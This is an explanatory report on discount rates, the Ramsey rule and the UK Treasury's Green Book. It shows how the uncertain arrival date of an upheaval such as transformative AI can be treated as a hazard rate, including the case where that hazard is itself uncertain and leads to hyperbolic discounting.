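# Discounting for time and discounting for an uncertain deadline: how a possible upheaval such as transformative AI changes the balance between near-term and long-term work

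## Why would anyone count a later benefit for less?

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Economists usually use a constant yearly rate. At 3% a year, a benefit worth £100 today counts for about £97 if it comes next year and about £74 in ten years. Governments use such rates to compare a railway with a hospital, and charities use them to compare health programmes. The chance that an upheaval will arrive first also reduces the weight of a later benefit, because a benefit that may never come is worth less than a certain one. For people who expect very capable AI within a decade or two, that chance can outweigh every other reason for discounting.

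In this report, "the event" means such an upheaval, whose date nobody knows. It could be a war or the collapse of an institution, but the main case is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress.

A researcher with a free year can spend it on direct work, which produces its benefit soon after she does it, such as testing a system that a company is about to release or advising a regulator on a draft rule. Or she can spend it on capacity, meaning the skills, people, money, organisations and knowledge that make later direct work more productive. She might learn a new branch of mathematics, or recruit and train two students. A donor with £100,000 faces the same choice, since she can fund a project this year or invest the money and fund a larger one in ten years. If the researcher has a long and settled career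 ahead of her, she would probably do well to train first. If an upheaval such as transformative AI might come in three years and make her new skills useless, the training may never produce a benefit. But she may also have reasons to prefer the earlier benefit that are unrelated to the upheaval, and she needs to identify them before she adds the risk of an upheaval to them.

### Four reasons that people run together

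Someone with a pure time preference gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, even when it is just as certain and the person who receives it is no better off. In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome calls this pure discounting. It applies to well-being itself, while other kinds of discounting apply to money or goods. If the yearly rate, δ, is 1%, a headache in 2096 counts for half as much as the same headache today.

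Growing wealth is a different reason to discount, because a pound does less good for someone who already has plenty. If people in 2056 are twice as rich as people now, an extra £100 will matter less to them, and a planner can count it for less without valuing their well-being any less. This reasoning works for money and the things money buys, but not obviously for curing a disease, since a rich patient welcomes a cure as much as a poor one.

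The donor also has to consider what her money could earn. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, £100,000 becomes about £163,000 in ten years, so a project that costs £100,000 today has to do more good than £163,000 would do then. She should count this return only once. If she is already comparing £100,000 today with £163,000 in ten years, discounting the later benefit by 5% a year would cancel the growth.

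A later benefit may also never arrive. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), imagine a blackbird waiting by a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows, which do not care about ripeness, may arrive first and eat them all. The blackbird should therefore count the ripe berries for less, at a rate equal to the crows' hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that they arrive, given that they have not arrived yet. Dasgupta and Maskin trace this explanation of discounting to a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari. It does not require impatience, because the bird would discount even if a berry on Friday were exactly as good as a berry on Monday.

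In ordinary talk, people often mix the risk with impatience. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a round-table discussion from November 2026, the health economist Matthew Taylor attributes the preference for early rewards partly to psychology ("I want it now!") and partly to the practical worry that circumstances may change first. These are separate reasons, because if the researcher learned for certain that the event could not happen before 2060, the risk would be zero until then but any impatience would remain.

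Part of what feels like pure impatience may be an inherited allowance for risk, though. Dasgupta and Maskin treat the urges of animals and people as products of evolution that stand in for full knowledge of the choices they face. If those urges already allow for risk, someone who adds a carefully estimated hazard rate to her gut feeling may be counting the same danger twice.

### The Ramsey rule

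Pure time preference and growing wealth make up the formula from which economists usually start. It carries the name of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. His aim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains, was practical: he wanted to know how much of its output a nation should save for the future. The rule is

discount rate = δ + η × consumption growth

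where consumption growth is the yearly rate at which the average person's consumption rises. The letter η, or curvature, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people consume more. With η at 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more pound. With η at 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

The multiplication comes from a standard assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5. An extra pound next year will be worth 1.02^(−1.5), or about 0.97, times as much as an extra pound now, a fall of roughly 3%, which is η times growth. Adding a δ of 1% gives a discount rate of 4%.

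At a discount rate of 4%, £1,000 in twenty years counts for £456 today. With δ at zero, the rate drops to 3% and the same sum counts for £554. One percentage point of pure time preference therefore cuts the benefit's present value by nearly a fifth over twenty years and by more than three-fifths over a century. This is why the dispute over such a small number matters so much for long-term planning.

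The return on money does not appear in the formula, but economists connect the two. If investments return 5% while the rule gives 4%, people would gain by saving more, and should keep doing so until the two rates are equal. The rates would be equal in an ideal economy but often differ in actual ones, and Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes two principles that compete when they do. The first is that a democratic government should discount as its citizens do in their private decisions. The second is that public investment should earn at least what the same money would earn in private hands. Only the first bears on δ. The second concerns what else the money could be used for, so someone who thinks pure time preference immoral can still accept it.

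### Is it wrong to prefer the present?

In print, Ramsey called the discounting of future enjoyments "ethically indefensible" (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018, *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*). He blamed it on a weak imagination, though he also worked out what would follow from a positive discount rate. Henry Sidgwick had already argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a point of view that takes in everybody, the date at which a person lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness. The argument rests on impartiality. A headache is as bad in Leeds as in London, and it is hard to see why its date should matter if its location does not.

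The economist John Quiggin (2012), in *"Future generations" are already here*, believes there is a knockdown argument against any utilitarianism that discounts future utility. He points out that many of the people we call "future generations" are alive now. Discounting well-being in the 2090s means counting the old age of a baby born this year for less than her grandfather's. A planner who wants to treat all living people equally cannot do that. The baby will later share the world with people not yet born, so the same reasoning extends to them.

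Ramsey's views may have been less settled than his verdict. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he had spoken as though he did discount the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) give the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was using his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate proper to a whole society in the published paper of 1928. The distinction is useful to the donor, who may favour the near future when spending her own holiday money and still think it wrong to do so when acting for others.

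Economists who keep a positive δ have several replies. The appeal to citizens' preferences is the weakest, because people not yet born have no say in it and nobody has measured those preferences well. In a 2023 review of the discount rate used by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found the estimates of those preferences extremely noisy and implausibly high.

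Kenneth Arrow raised a stronger objection in 1999. He accepted that equal treatment of generations has moral force, but denied that any one generation must make extreme sacrifices for the rest. In a simple model where capital always earns the same return, society ought to save a share of income equal to (return − δ) / (η × return). With δ at zero and η at 1.5, the required sacrifice is large, at two-thirds of income. With the same η, a return of 5% and a δ of 2%, it falls to 40%. But the result depends heavily on the model. An η of 3 lowers the share to a third even with no pure time preference, and the share changes if returns diminish as capital accumulates. The objection also doesn't obviously apply to a single donor, who is not setting a nation's savings. Rethink Priorities came across similar theoretical results, in which a zero δ has absurd consequences, and judged that they would not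 apply in GiveWell's case.

Tjalling Koopmans raised a more abstract problem with counting every year equally. If the future is endless, any tolerable plan then produces infinite total well-being, so comparing totals cannot show which plan is better. Koopmans proved that preferences over endless futures must include some impatience if they satisfy a few natural-looking conditions. The proof has less force for someone who doubts that the future is endless. If humanity has a steady chance of ending each year, the expected number of future years is finite, and plans can be compared by their expected total well-being without any pure time preference.

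Opinion on the moral question leans towards Ramsey. Rethink Priorities found that most philosophers who write on the subject favour a δ of zero, and that zero was also the most common answer in a large survey of experts on discounting. Few organisations use zero, but many of the positive figures they label δ are allowances for uncertainty.

The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, is the best-known example. Stern agreed with Ramsey but still set δ at 0.1% a year, solely because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefit. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%. Strictly speaking, then, Stern's pure time preference was zero and the 0.1% was a hazard rate. With η at 1 and growth of about 1.3%, the whole discount rate came to 1.4%. At that rate, £1 million of climate damage a hundred years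 away counts for about £249,000, compared with about £32,000 at a constant 3.5%. This difference helps explain why other economists were quick to attack Stern's choice of δ.

### The British official rate

From 2003 until the autumn of 2026, the standard discount rate in the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, was 3.5%. Of this, 0.5% was for pure time preference, 2% was for growth and 1% was for "catastrophic risk". According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, catastrophic risk covered such things as natural disasters unrelated to the project. The 1% also included a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when incomes are already high. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, found that the 1% mixed existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence,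 "each in unspecified quantities", so nobody could have said how much of it was for an event like transformative AI.

The government has cut the rate to 3%, which raises the present value of £100 in thirty years from about £36 to about £41. The University of York (2026) reported that the Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The Treasury's announcement does not list them, so the breakdown in the right-hand column is the reviewers' proposal and may differ from the Treasury's own.

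| Part of the rate | Old rate | Freeman and Groom's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η × consumption growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding up, after a check against bond yields, a survey and foreign practice | none | 0.125% |
| Catastrophic risk (old) or project risk (new) | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

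The reviewers kept δ at 0.5%, although they conceded that there is little good evidence on it. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had urged them to set it to zero, arguing that any higher figure is hard to justify morally. The reviewers preferred to deal with the moral question separately, by having projects that affect several generations report their undiscounted benefits over time so that people could argue about fairness.

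The minus sign in the table reflects the risk of a deep slump, which is a reason to discount less. A slump leaves people poorer but still there, so a safe benefit that reaches them then is worth more to them than in good times. By the same logic, Freeman and Groom propose a rate of only 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness, which do most good when things go badly. The risk of a disaster is a reason to discount more when the disaster would destroy the benefit, as the crows do.

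The final 1% remains, but it now represents the tendency of ordinary projects to do well when the economy does well. Freeman and Groom would remove the risk of obsolescence from the discount rate and have officials lower the expected benefit instead. The two methods can give the same answer, because the present value of a benefit t years away is the expected benefit divided by (1 + discount rate)^t, and a smaller numerator has the same effect as a larger denominator. Lowering the benefit is still the better practice, because officials then have to decide which benefit is at risk and from what. A scheme to train translators, for example, is plainly more exposed to advances in AI than a flood wall is.

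The reviewers doubt that any standard rate is suitable for projects large enough to affect the growth of the whole economy, and they recommend a full analysis of who gains and loses. Transformative AI could create the same problem for projects that don't affect growth themselves. If it doubled consumption growth from 1.5% to 3%, the growth term in their formula would rise from 1.875% to 3.75%. That increase doesn't account for the chance that AI makes the project pointless.

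## How does a possible upheaval become a discount rate?

A benefit that the event would cancel has its full value if it arrives before the event and none if it arrives after. To value it today, a planner needs the probability that the event has not happened by the time the benefit is due. This is the survival probability, S(t), where t is the number of years from now. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. A benefit of size B due in t years has an expected value of B × S(t).

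In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies this calculation to a book he might write. He allows about five years for planning the book, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication and reaching readers, and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. S(5) is therefore about 80%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if no event threatened it. Ord used to believe that AI was too close for another book to be worthwhile, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, since the loss is only a fifth.

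A discount rate is useful when a project produces benefits at many dates and the planner wants a weight for each. Ord had only one date and one probability, so he did not need a rate.

### A constant hazard

Suppose the event has a 10% chance of happening in any year that it has not already happened. The chance of getting through one year is 0.9, through two years 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and through t years 0.9^t. Economists usually let the hazard act continuously instead of once a year. In a short time dt, the event happens with probability λ × dt, so the survival probability loses that fraction of whatever is left:

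dS/dt = −λS

The only curve that starts at 1 and shrinks in this way is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. This is the formula for continuously compounded interest with a minus sign in front of the rate.

A planner with a pure time preference also multiplies each benefit by e^(−δt). Her full weight on a benefit in year t is

e^(−δt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(δ+λ)t)

Multiplying the two weights adds the two rates. A hazard of 3% with a δ of 1% gives exactly the same weights as a δ of 4% with no hazard, so nobody could tell from the weights alone which the planner had in mind.

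The result goes back to *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965), which considers a person who does not know how long she will live. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains that Yaari multiplied the value of what she consumes at each age by the chance that she is still alive. Her discount rate is then her mortality rate plus her rate of time preference. The algebra is the same if the upheaval takes the place of her death.

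The British government uses a sum of this kind to discount health benefits. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets a rate of 1.5% for health and life benefits. It drops the growth term and keeps the 0.5% for pure time preference and the 1% for catastrophic risk. At 1.5%, a health benefit due in twenty years keeps 74% of its value. At 0.5% it would keep about 91%, so most of the reduction comes from the risk allowance.

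Freeman and Groom warn that the shortcut works only if the hazard is constant and neither policy nor the state of the economy affects it. They think it may be adequate for a small background risk. A planner who expects the hazard to change, or hopes to change it herself, has to model it directly.

### What an endless stream of benefits is worth

Suppose the researcher sets up a testing service that does one unit of good a year until the event makes it useless. If the event comes in T years, the service does T units of good. Its expected total is E[T], the average time until the event, which is called the expected horizon. She could also find this total by adding up the survival probabilities, which are the chances that the service is still useful in each year. Both methods count the same units of good, so the survival probabilities add up to the expected horizon.

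For example, suppose the event is equally likely to come after one, two or six years. The expected horizon is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3, or three years. The service is certain to complete its first year, has a two-thirds chance of completing its second, and has a one-third chance of completing each of the next four. These chances add up to 1 + 2/3 + 4/3, which is also three.

In continuous time the equality reads

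E[T] = ∫ t f(t) dt = ∫ S(t) dt

where both integrals run from today onwards without limit and f(t) is the arrival density, the probability per year that the event happens at time t. Integration by parts turns the first integral into the second, and Bommier uses the same step to derive Yaari's weights. With a constant hazard, the area under the curve e^(−λt) is 1/λ, so a hazard of 10% a year means an expected horizon of ten years.

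A service that could in principle run forever is then worth only ten years of its output, even to someone with no pure time preference, who cares about the last year of the service as much as the first. For someone with a pure time preference of δ, the value falls further, to 1/(δ+λ) years of output.

The survival probabilities add up to the expected horizon whatever the pattern of risk, but the horizon equals 1/λ only when the hazard is constant. The horizon limits the expected total only if it is finite. If there were a 5% chance that the event would never come, a service that could otherwise last forever would have an infinite expected total, and only time preference or some other risk could make it finite.

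### Seven years and a thousand years

Forecasters often state a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Setting S(t) to one half at that date gives the constant hazard:

λ = ln 2 / median ≈ 0.693 / median

A median of seven years falls near the end of 2033. This is between Ord's median of 2038 and the 2030 of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, although Kokotajlo's date is for a slightly different milestone, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a seven-year median, the hazard is 0.693 / 7, or about 9.9% a year. The chance that the event happens within a year is slightly lower, at 9.4%, because the hazard applies to the probability that it hasn't happened yet, which falls during the year.

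The expected horizon is 1/0.099, or about ten years. It is longer than the median because the event may come very late. On these numbers, the event has a one in four chance of being more than fourteen years away and a one in eight chance of being more than twenty-one. A constant hazard also implies that if five years pass without the event, the expected wait from then on is still ten years. Few forecasters would accept that as a literal description of AI.

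The table compares this case with a hazard of 0.1% a year, which was Stern's allowance for human extinction.

| | λ = 9.9%, δ = 0 | λ = 9.9%, δ = 1% | λ = 0.1%, δ = 0 | λ = 0.1%, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a benefit in 5 years | 61% | 58% | 99.5% | 95% |
| In 10 years | 37% | 34% | 99% | 90% |
| In 20 years | 14% | 11% | 98% | 80% |
| In 50 years | 0.7% | 0.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Worth of an endless stream, in years of output | 10.1 | 9.2 | 1,000 | 91 |

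With the seven-year median, a benefit twenty years away keeps about 14% of its value. Adding a δ of 1% lowers that to about 11%. The argument over time preference, which matters so much for climate policy, matters little here, and far less than the planner's beliefs about when the upheaval will come. A median of twelve years, roughly Ord's, implies a hazard of 5.8% a year, and the same benefit keeps 31% of its value. A median of four years, which was Kokotajlo's when Ord wrote, implies a hazard of 17% a year and leaves about 3%.

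If the benefit is a sum of money, the growth term from the Ramsey rule is added to the discount rate. With Freeman and Groom's figure of 1.875% for that term, the seven-year median and a δ of 1%, the total rate is about 12.8%, and more than three-quarters of it still comes from the hazard. At that rate, a sum due in twenty years keeps about 8% of its value.

At a hazard of 0.1%, by contrast, δ matters more than the risk. The expected horizon is a thousand years, and the risk takes only 2% off a benefit twenty years away. A δ of 1% takes off a further 18 percentage points. It also reduces the value of an endless stream of output from 1,000 years' worth to 91. Someone planning against this hazard can more or less ignore the risk, at least for a few decades, but she must still decide whether Ramsey was right about δ. The two rates count equally when the hazard is also 1%, which puts the median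 time to the upheaval at about 69 years.

Small differences between low yearly hazards can reflect large disagreements about the chance of survival. The median formula is a special case of λ = −ln S(t) / t, which converts any probability S(t) of surviving t years into a constant yearly rate. Freeman and Groom apply it to the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 suggestion that humanity had roughly an even chance of surviving the century, and get 0.7% a year. An earlier estimate of 1%, which influenced the British rate, may look modest, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction within a hundred years.

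### How a hazard differs from impatience

Although the formula treats δ and λ alike, people have different reasons for them. The hazard λ is a belief about the world, so news should change it. A person might change her δ after reading Sidgwick, but it would be strange to change it because a new AI model did well on a test. Ord describes how, within five years, the average forecast of the time until human-level AI on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about fifty years to about five. If those figures are medians, the implied hazard rose from 1.4% to 14% a year, and someone who trusted the site should have raised her λ tenfold. Forecasts can also move later, as Kokotajlo's has since 2023, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has moved earlier.

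Organisations that include a hazard in a general discount rate may forget to revise it. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises GiveWell for this. GiveWell discounted at 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the possibility of major changes in the world. The post uses a forecast with a median arrival of transformative AI in 18 years, which implies a chance of 3.8% a year. A survey of 738 experts gave a median of 37 years, which implies 1.9% a year. Raising GiveWell's rate from 4% to 7% to reflect the shorter forecast would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of its deworming charities by about 45%. Even a rise to 5% would cut it by 19%.

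Readers of the post objected that the arrival of AI might not cancel the benefits, because AI could take years to reach the poorest countries, and a child saved from disease might gain more from her life if medicine improved dramatically. A second difference between a hazard and impatience is therefore that a hazard reduces only the benefits that the event would cancel, while pure time preference reduces every later benefit at the same rate. Suppose a donor with a δ of 1% and a median of seven years until the event compares training AI auditors with planting a wood. The event would make the auditors' skills useless, but people would enjoy the wood either way. In year twenty, she should give the auditors' work a weight of 11% and the wood a weight of 82%. A single rate would misjudge at least one of them, though working out what the event would cancel can be the hardest part of the exercise.

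The planner also has to decide whose survival matters. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who each face a constant yearly chance m of dying, while humanity faces a constant yearly chance M of extinction, with transformative AI among the possible causes. A selfish person treats her own death and human extinction alike, so she discounts at m + M (strictly m + M − mM, to avoid counting the overlap between the two risks twice). For a family or community where births exactly replace deaths, the discount rate is M alone.

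Freeman and Groom argue that governments should not discount for individual mortality. They imagine two societies with the same population and well-being at every date. Everybody dies at 65 in the first and at 70 in the second, and a new person immediately replaces each person who dies. A government that discounted for individual deaths would give the future less weight in the first society, merely because its beneficiaries change more often. The researcher can apply the same test to her own plans. If her knowledge exists only in her head, her death or retirement would end its benefits, so she should add those risks to the hazard. She should add much less if she has taught two students who will carry on the work.

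Someone who rejects pure time preference must still discount for the hazard, because ignoring it would treat an uncertain benefit as certain. This is compatible with Ramsey's and Sidgwick's view, since a benefit to the people of 2046 counts in full if they are there to receive it. The planner gives it less weight today only because it may never reach them. Freeman and Groom accordingly describe the hazard as "a probability of existence" and keep it out of their estimate of δ. The people in Growiec and Prettner's model also have no pure time preference, but they still discount for the risk of extinction, and do so more heavily when they think it more likely.

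The simple sum assumes that risk to the total doesn't matter. Yaari adds up the good done in each year and considers only the expected total, while Bommier considers a person who dislikes gambling with that total. Suppose the event will come after either one year or three, with even chances, and the researcher does one unit of good in each year before it. She can add one unit in the first year or two in the third. The third year has only an even chance of happening, so the expected gain is one unit either way. The early unit would bring her total to 2 or 4, and the late units would bring it to 1 or 5. If she dislikes the wider gamble, she will choose the early unit, so she discounts the third year by more than the hazard alone implies, despite having no pure time preference.

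A donor who only wants to do as much expected good as possible can ignore this complication and add the two rates. A donor who especially wants to have achieved something even if the event comes early should discount more steeply. Bommier proves that, as long as the pattern of risk stays the same, aversion to this sort of gamble can lead to the same choices as any positive rate of time preference, so it is hard to tell the two apart from people's behavior. Seeing how people react when the risk changes could help to distinguish them. In Yaari's model, an extra percentage point of hazard adds exactly one point to the discount rate, but in Bommier's it may add considerably more.

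## What if the hazard is unknown or changes over time?

A median of seven years implies a hazard of 9.9% only if the hazard is constant. If it is, the median also determines every other date in the forecast. The date by which the event is 90% likely to have happened is always about 3.3 times as far away as the median, and the 10% date is about 0.15 times as far. Ord's median for transformative AI is twelve years, so a constant hazard would put his 10% date less than two years away and his 90% date about forty years away. He instead puts them at three years and a hundred years. He therefore thinks a very early arrival is less likely, and a very long wait much more likely, than a constant hazard implies.

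Ord's probabilities for all the possible dates make up his timeline distribution. To find the hazard at a given time, a planner divides the arrival density by the survival probability:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Suppose the event is certain to come within five years and, as seen from today, has a 20% chance of coming in each year. As each year passes without the event, the chance that it comes in the next year rises, from 20% at the start to 25%, 33%, 50% and finally 100%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come no later than 2030. Anyone who believes this must expect the hazard to rise steeply as 2030 approaches.

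When the hazard varies, the planner adds it up over the years to get the survival probability:

S(t) = e^(−∫h(u)du)

where the integral runs from today to year t. A hazard of 5% for ten years followed by 20% for five adds up to 1.5, so the chance of getting through all fifteen years is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. Her discount rate at any moment is now δ + h(t).

### Two possible hazards

A planner may also be unsure what the hazard is. Suppose the donor gives equal credence to two accounts of AI. In one, the companies are close to their goal and the hazard is 30% a year. In the other, present methods will stall and the hazard is 1%. She might average the two and discount at 15.5%. That is right for the first few months but increasingly wrong afterwards, because she needs to average the survival probabilities and not the rates:

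S(t) = ½e^(−0.3t) + ½e^(−0.01t)

| Years without the event | Credence in the 30% hazard | Effective hazard | S(t) | S(t) with a constant 15.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 11.4% | 76% | 73% |
| 5 | 19% | 6.5% | 59% | 46% |
| 10 | 5% | 2.5% | 48% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 0.04% |

The effective hazard falls because she revises her estimate as quiet years pass, even though the true hazard stays the same. She would have had only a 5% chance of seeing ten quiet years if the hazard were 30%, but a 90% chance if it were 1%. After ten such years, she should therefore be about 95% sure that the hazard is 1%.

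A benefit due in twenty years keeps 41% of its value, nine times what it would keep at the averaged rate. The median horizon is 8.4 years, but the expected horizon is about 52 years, of which 50 come from the slow case. A constant hazard with the same median would give an expected horizon of only twelve years. The expected horizon depends heavily on the slow hazard, which she probably knows very poorly. If the slow hazard were 2% instead of 1%, the expected horizon would drop to 27 years, while the median would fall only to 6.9.

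### A whole range of hazards

In a 1998 paper, Peter Sozou extended this argument from two possible hazards to a continuous range. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the steps. The planner believes the hazard is constant but doesn't know its value. Her credence in each value λ follows an exponential curve with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are possible but rare:

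p(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k)

She then averages the survival curves e^(−λt), weighting each by her credence in it:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This curve is a hyperbola, so discounting by it is called hyperbolic discounting. Its hazard is k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and halves by year 1/k. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives an everyday reason for the shape. A deal that has lasted 80 months is probably sound, so it will probably last to 100 months.

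The median is 1/k, because S(t) reaches one half when kt is 1. The next table uses a k of 10% a year, which gives a median of ten years, and compares the result with a constant hazard that has the same median.

| Years from now | S(t) with an unknown hazard | S(t) with a constant 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 33% | 25% |
| 50 | 17% | 3% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.1% |

Two planners with these beliefs would give the same median, but their valuations of a benefit due in fifty years would differ by a factor of more than five.

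The expected horizon in Sozou's case is infinite. The survival probabilities add up to about 18 years by year 50, 24 by year 100 and 46 by year 1,000, and the total keeps growing without limit. A known hazard of λ gives a horizon of 1/λ, and Sozou's planner gives enough credence to hazards near zero to make the average of 1/λ infinite. This result deserves little weight, because nobody has good evidence about how much credence to give a hazard of one in a million. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) uses a more flexible family of curves, the gamma distributions, which includes Sozou's. Another curve in that family has the same mean hazard of 10% but gives little credence to hazards near zero, and its expected horizon is only 20 years.

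Uncertainty about the hazard also makes pure time preference (δ) matter more. With the constant 6.9% hazard, cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the value of an endless stream from 12.6 years of output to 14.2. In Sozou's case, the same cut doubles it, from about 20 years to 41. So the moral argument over δ matters a lot to a planner who thinks the event is near but isn't sure.

Sozou's planner assumes that the true hazard is constant, which is doubtful for AI while companies spend more on it every year. Halevy's model allows the true hazard to rise. He was thinking of human mortality, which increases with age, although each person is unsure how frail she is. If she starts with Sozou's spread of beliefs, her estimate of the hazard falls over time as long as its initial mean exceeds the true hazard's yearly growth rate. Suppose the initial mean is 10%. If the true hazard grows by 5% a year, her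 estimate drops to 7.2% after she survives ten years, because what she learns from surviving outweighs the growth. If it grows by 15% a year, her estimate rises to 13.5%.

People seem to have beliefs of roughly this kind. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports an experiment in which participants estimated their chances of receiving a delayed reward. The estimates fell with delay along a hyperbola rather than an exponential curve, and people whose estimates fell faster also discounted delayed rewards more steeply. In artificial intelligence, Fedus and colleagues built a learning program that approximates hyperbolic discounting by combining values learned at many constant discount rates.

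### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

In the donor's example, the effective hazard ended up at 1%, the lower of the two. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this in 1998. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) summarizes his result as follows: if each possible rate settles at some long-run level, the effective rate approaches the lowest of those levels. This happens because, after enough time, the higher-rate cases contribute almost nothing to the average survival probability.

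The theorem holds for any nonzero credence in the lowest rate, but a small credence delays the effect. If the donor gave the 1% hazard only 5% of her credence, her effective hazard would still be about 16% after ten quiet years and would fall to 2.6% only after twenty. The effect is also slower when the rates are closer together. When Anchugina and colleagues give equal credence to rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the effective rate starts at 2% and is still about 1.4% after a century. Beliefs about AI are much further apart, so Weitzman's "far future" can arrive within a planner's career.

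Weitzman's argument caused a long dispute in its original setting, where the unknown rate was the return on money. Christian Gollier pointed out that a planner who averages what money will grow to, instead of what future money is worth today, should use the highest rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. The puzzle doesn't arise for a hazard, because the planner wants the probability that the benefit arrives, and that is the average of its probabilities in each possible case.

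A planner might also accept Sozou's curve but be unsure of k. Suppose she gives equal credence to two forecasters, one whose curve has a median of five years and one whose curve has a median of twenty. Anchugina and colleagues prove that in the far future she should use the harmonic mean of the two values of k. That is 8%, which corresponds to a median of 12.5 years, the ordinary average of the two medians. Both forecasts still affect the far-future result because each already allows for very long waits.

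The hazard rate could also drift over time. In *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, Farmer and Geanakoplos study interest rates that are known today but change randomly afterward. Said explains that discounting in their model is close to exponential at first and becomes hyperbolic in the distant future, as uncertainty about the rate builds up. Their result is about interest rates, but the same averaging applies to a hazard rate that may rise or fall with the pace of research.

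### When do people go back on their plans?

Hyperbolic discounting has a bad reputation among economists because it can make people reverse their own plans. Said describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people would choose $50 now over $100 in six months, but $100 in nine months over $50 in three. The second choice is the same as the first, only three months later. If these people still prefer the immediate $50 once the three months have passed, they will reverse their earlier decision. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that, when there is no risk, only discounting at a constant rate avoids such reversals.

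A planner with an uncertain hazard can show Ainslie's pattern without reversing a plan. Suppose the researcher can publish a guide now that does 10 units of good, or a better one in five years that does 14. With Sozou's curve and a k of 10%, the later guide is worth 14 × 67%, or 9.3 units, so she publishes now. If the choice were between 10 units in year five and 14 in year ten, the options would be worth 6.7 and 7.0 units, so she would plan to wait.

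Now suppose year five arrives without the event. Having seen five quiet years, she should lower her estimate of the hazard. After s quiet years, the chance of surviving another t is

S(s + t) / S(s) = 1 / (1 + k′t), where k′ = k / (1 + ks)

Her k has fallen from 10% to 6.7%, so the later guide is now worth 14 × 75%, or 10.5 units. She waits, as she planned to. If she had reused her original curve, she would have valued the later guide at 9.3 units and broken her plan by publishing the weaker one.

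Omar Azfar made this point in 1999 for a planner who faces an unknown constant hazard and has a constant pure time preference. Halevy extends it to any pattern of hazard, proving that a planner who updates her beliefs correctly keeps to her plans if and only if her pure time preference δ is constant. He also proves that such a planner shows Ainslie's pattern exactly when her hazard is falling. So an outsider who sees only one set of her choices can't tell whether she is impulsive or sensibly allowing for risk.

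Suppose instead that a planner is unsure about δ itself. She is undecided between Ramsey's zero and a rate of 3%, so she averages the two discount curves. Her effective rate will fall with distance, just as it does with an unknown hazard, but five years without an upheaval will give her no evidence about which δ is right. She will therefore start again each year from the same steep curve and may well reverse her plans. Halevy credits Azfar with noticing this flaw in Weitzman's version, in which the discount rate is unknown.

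Dasgupta and Maskin doubt that Sozou's theory explains the reversals people actually make. They borrow an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's theory predicts the opposite, since a taxpayer who has seen no sign of a reprieve should lower her estimate of the hazard and be even more determined to finish early. Strictly, if she had allowed in February for what she would learn by April, her preference shouldn't change at all, and she still wouldn't put the work off. The chance of having to do the task on 15 April, given that she had to do it on 1 April, would be the same as it was in February.

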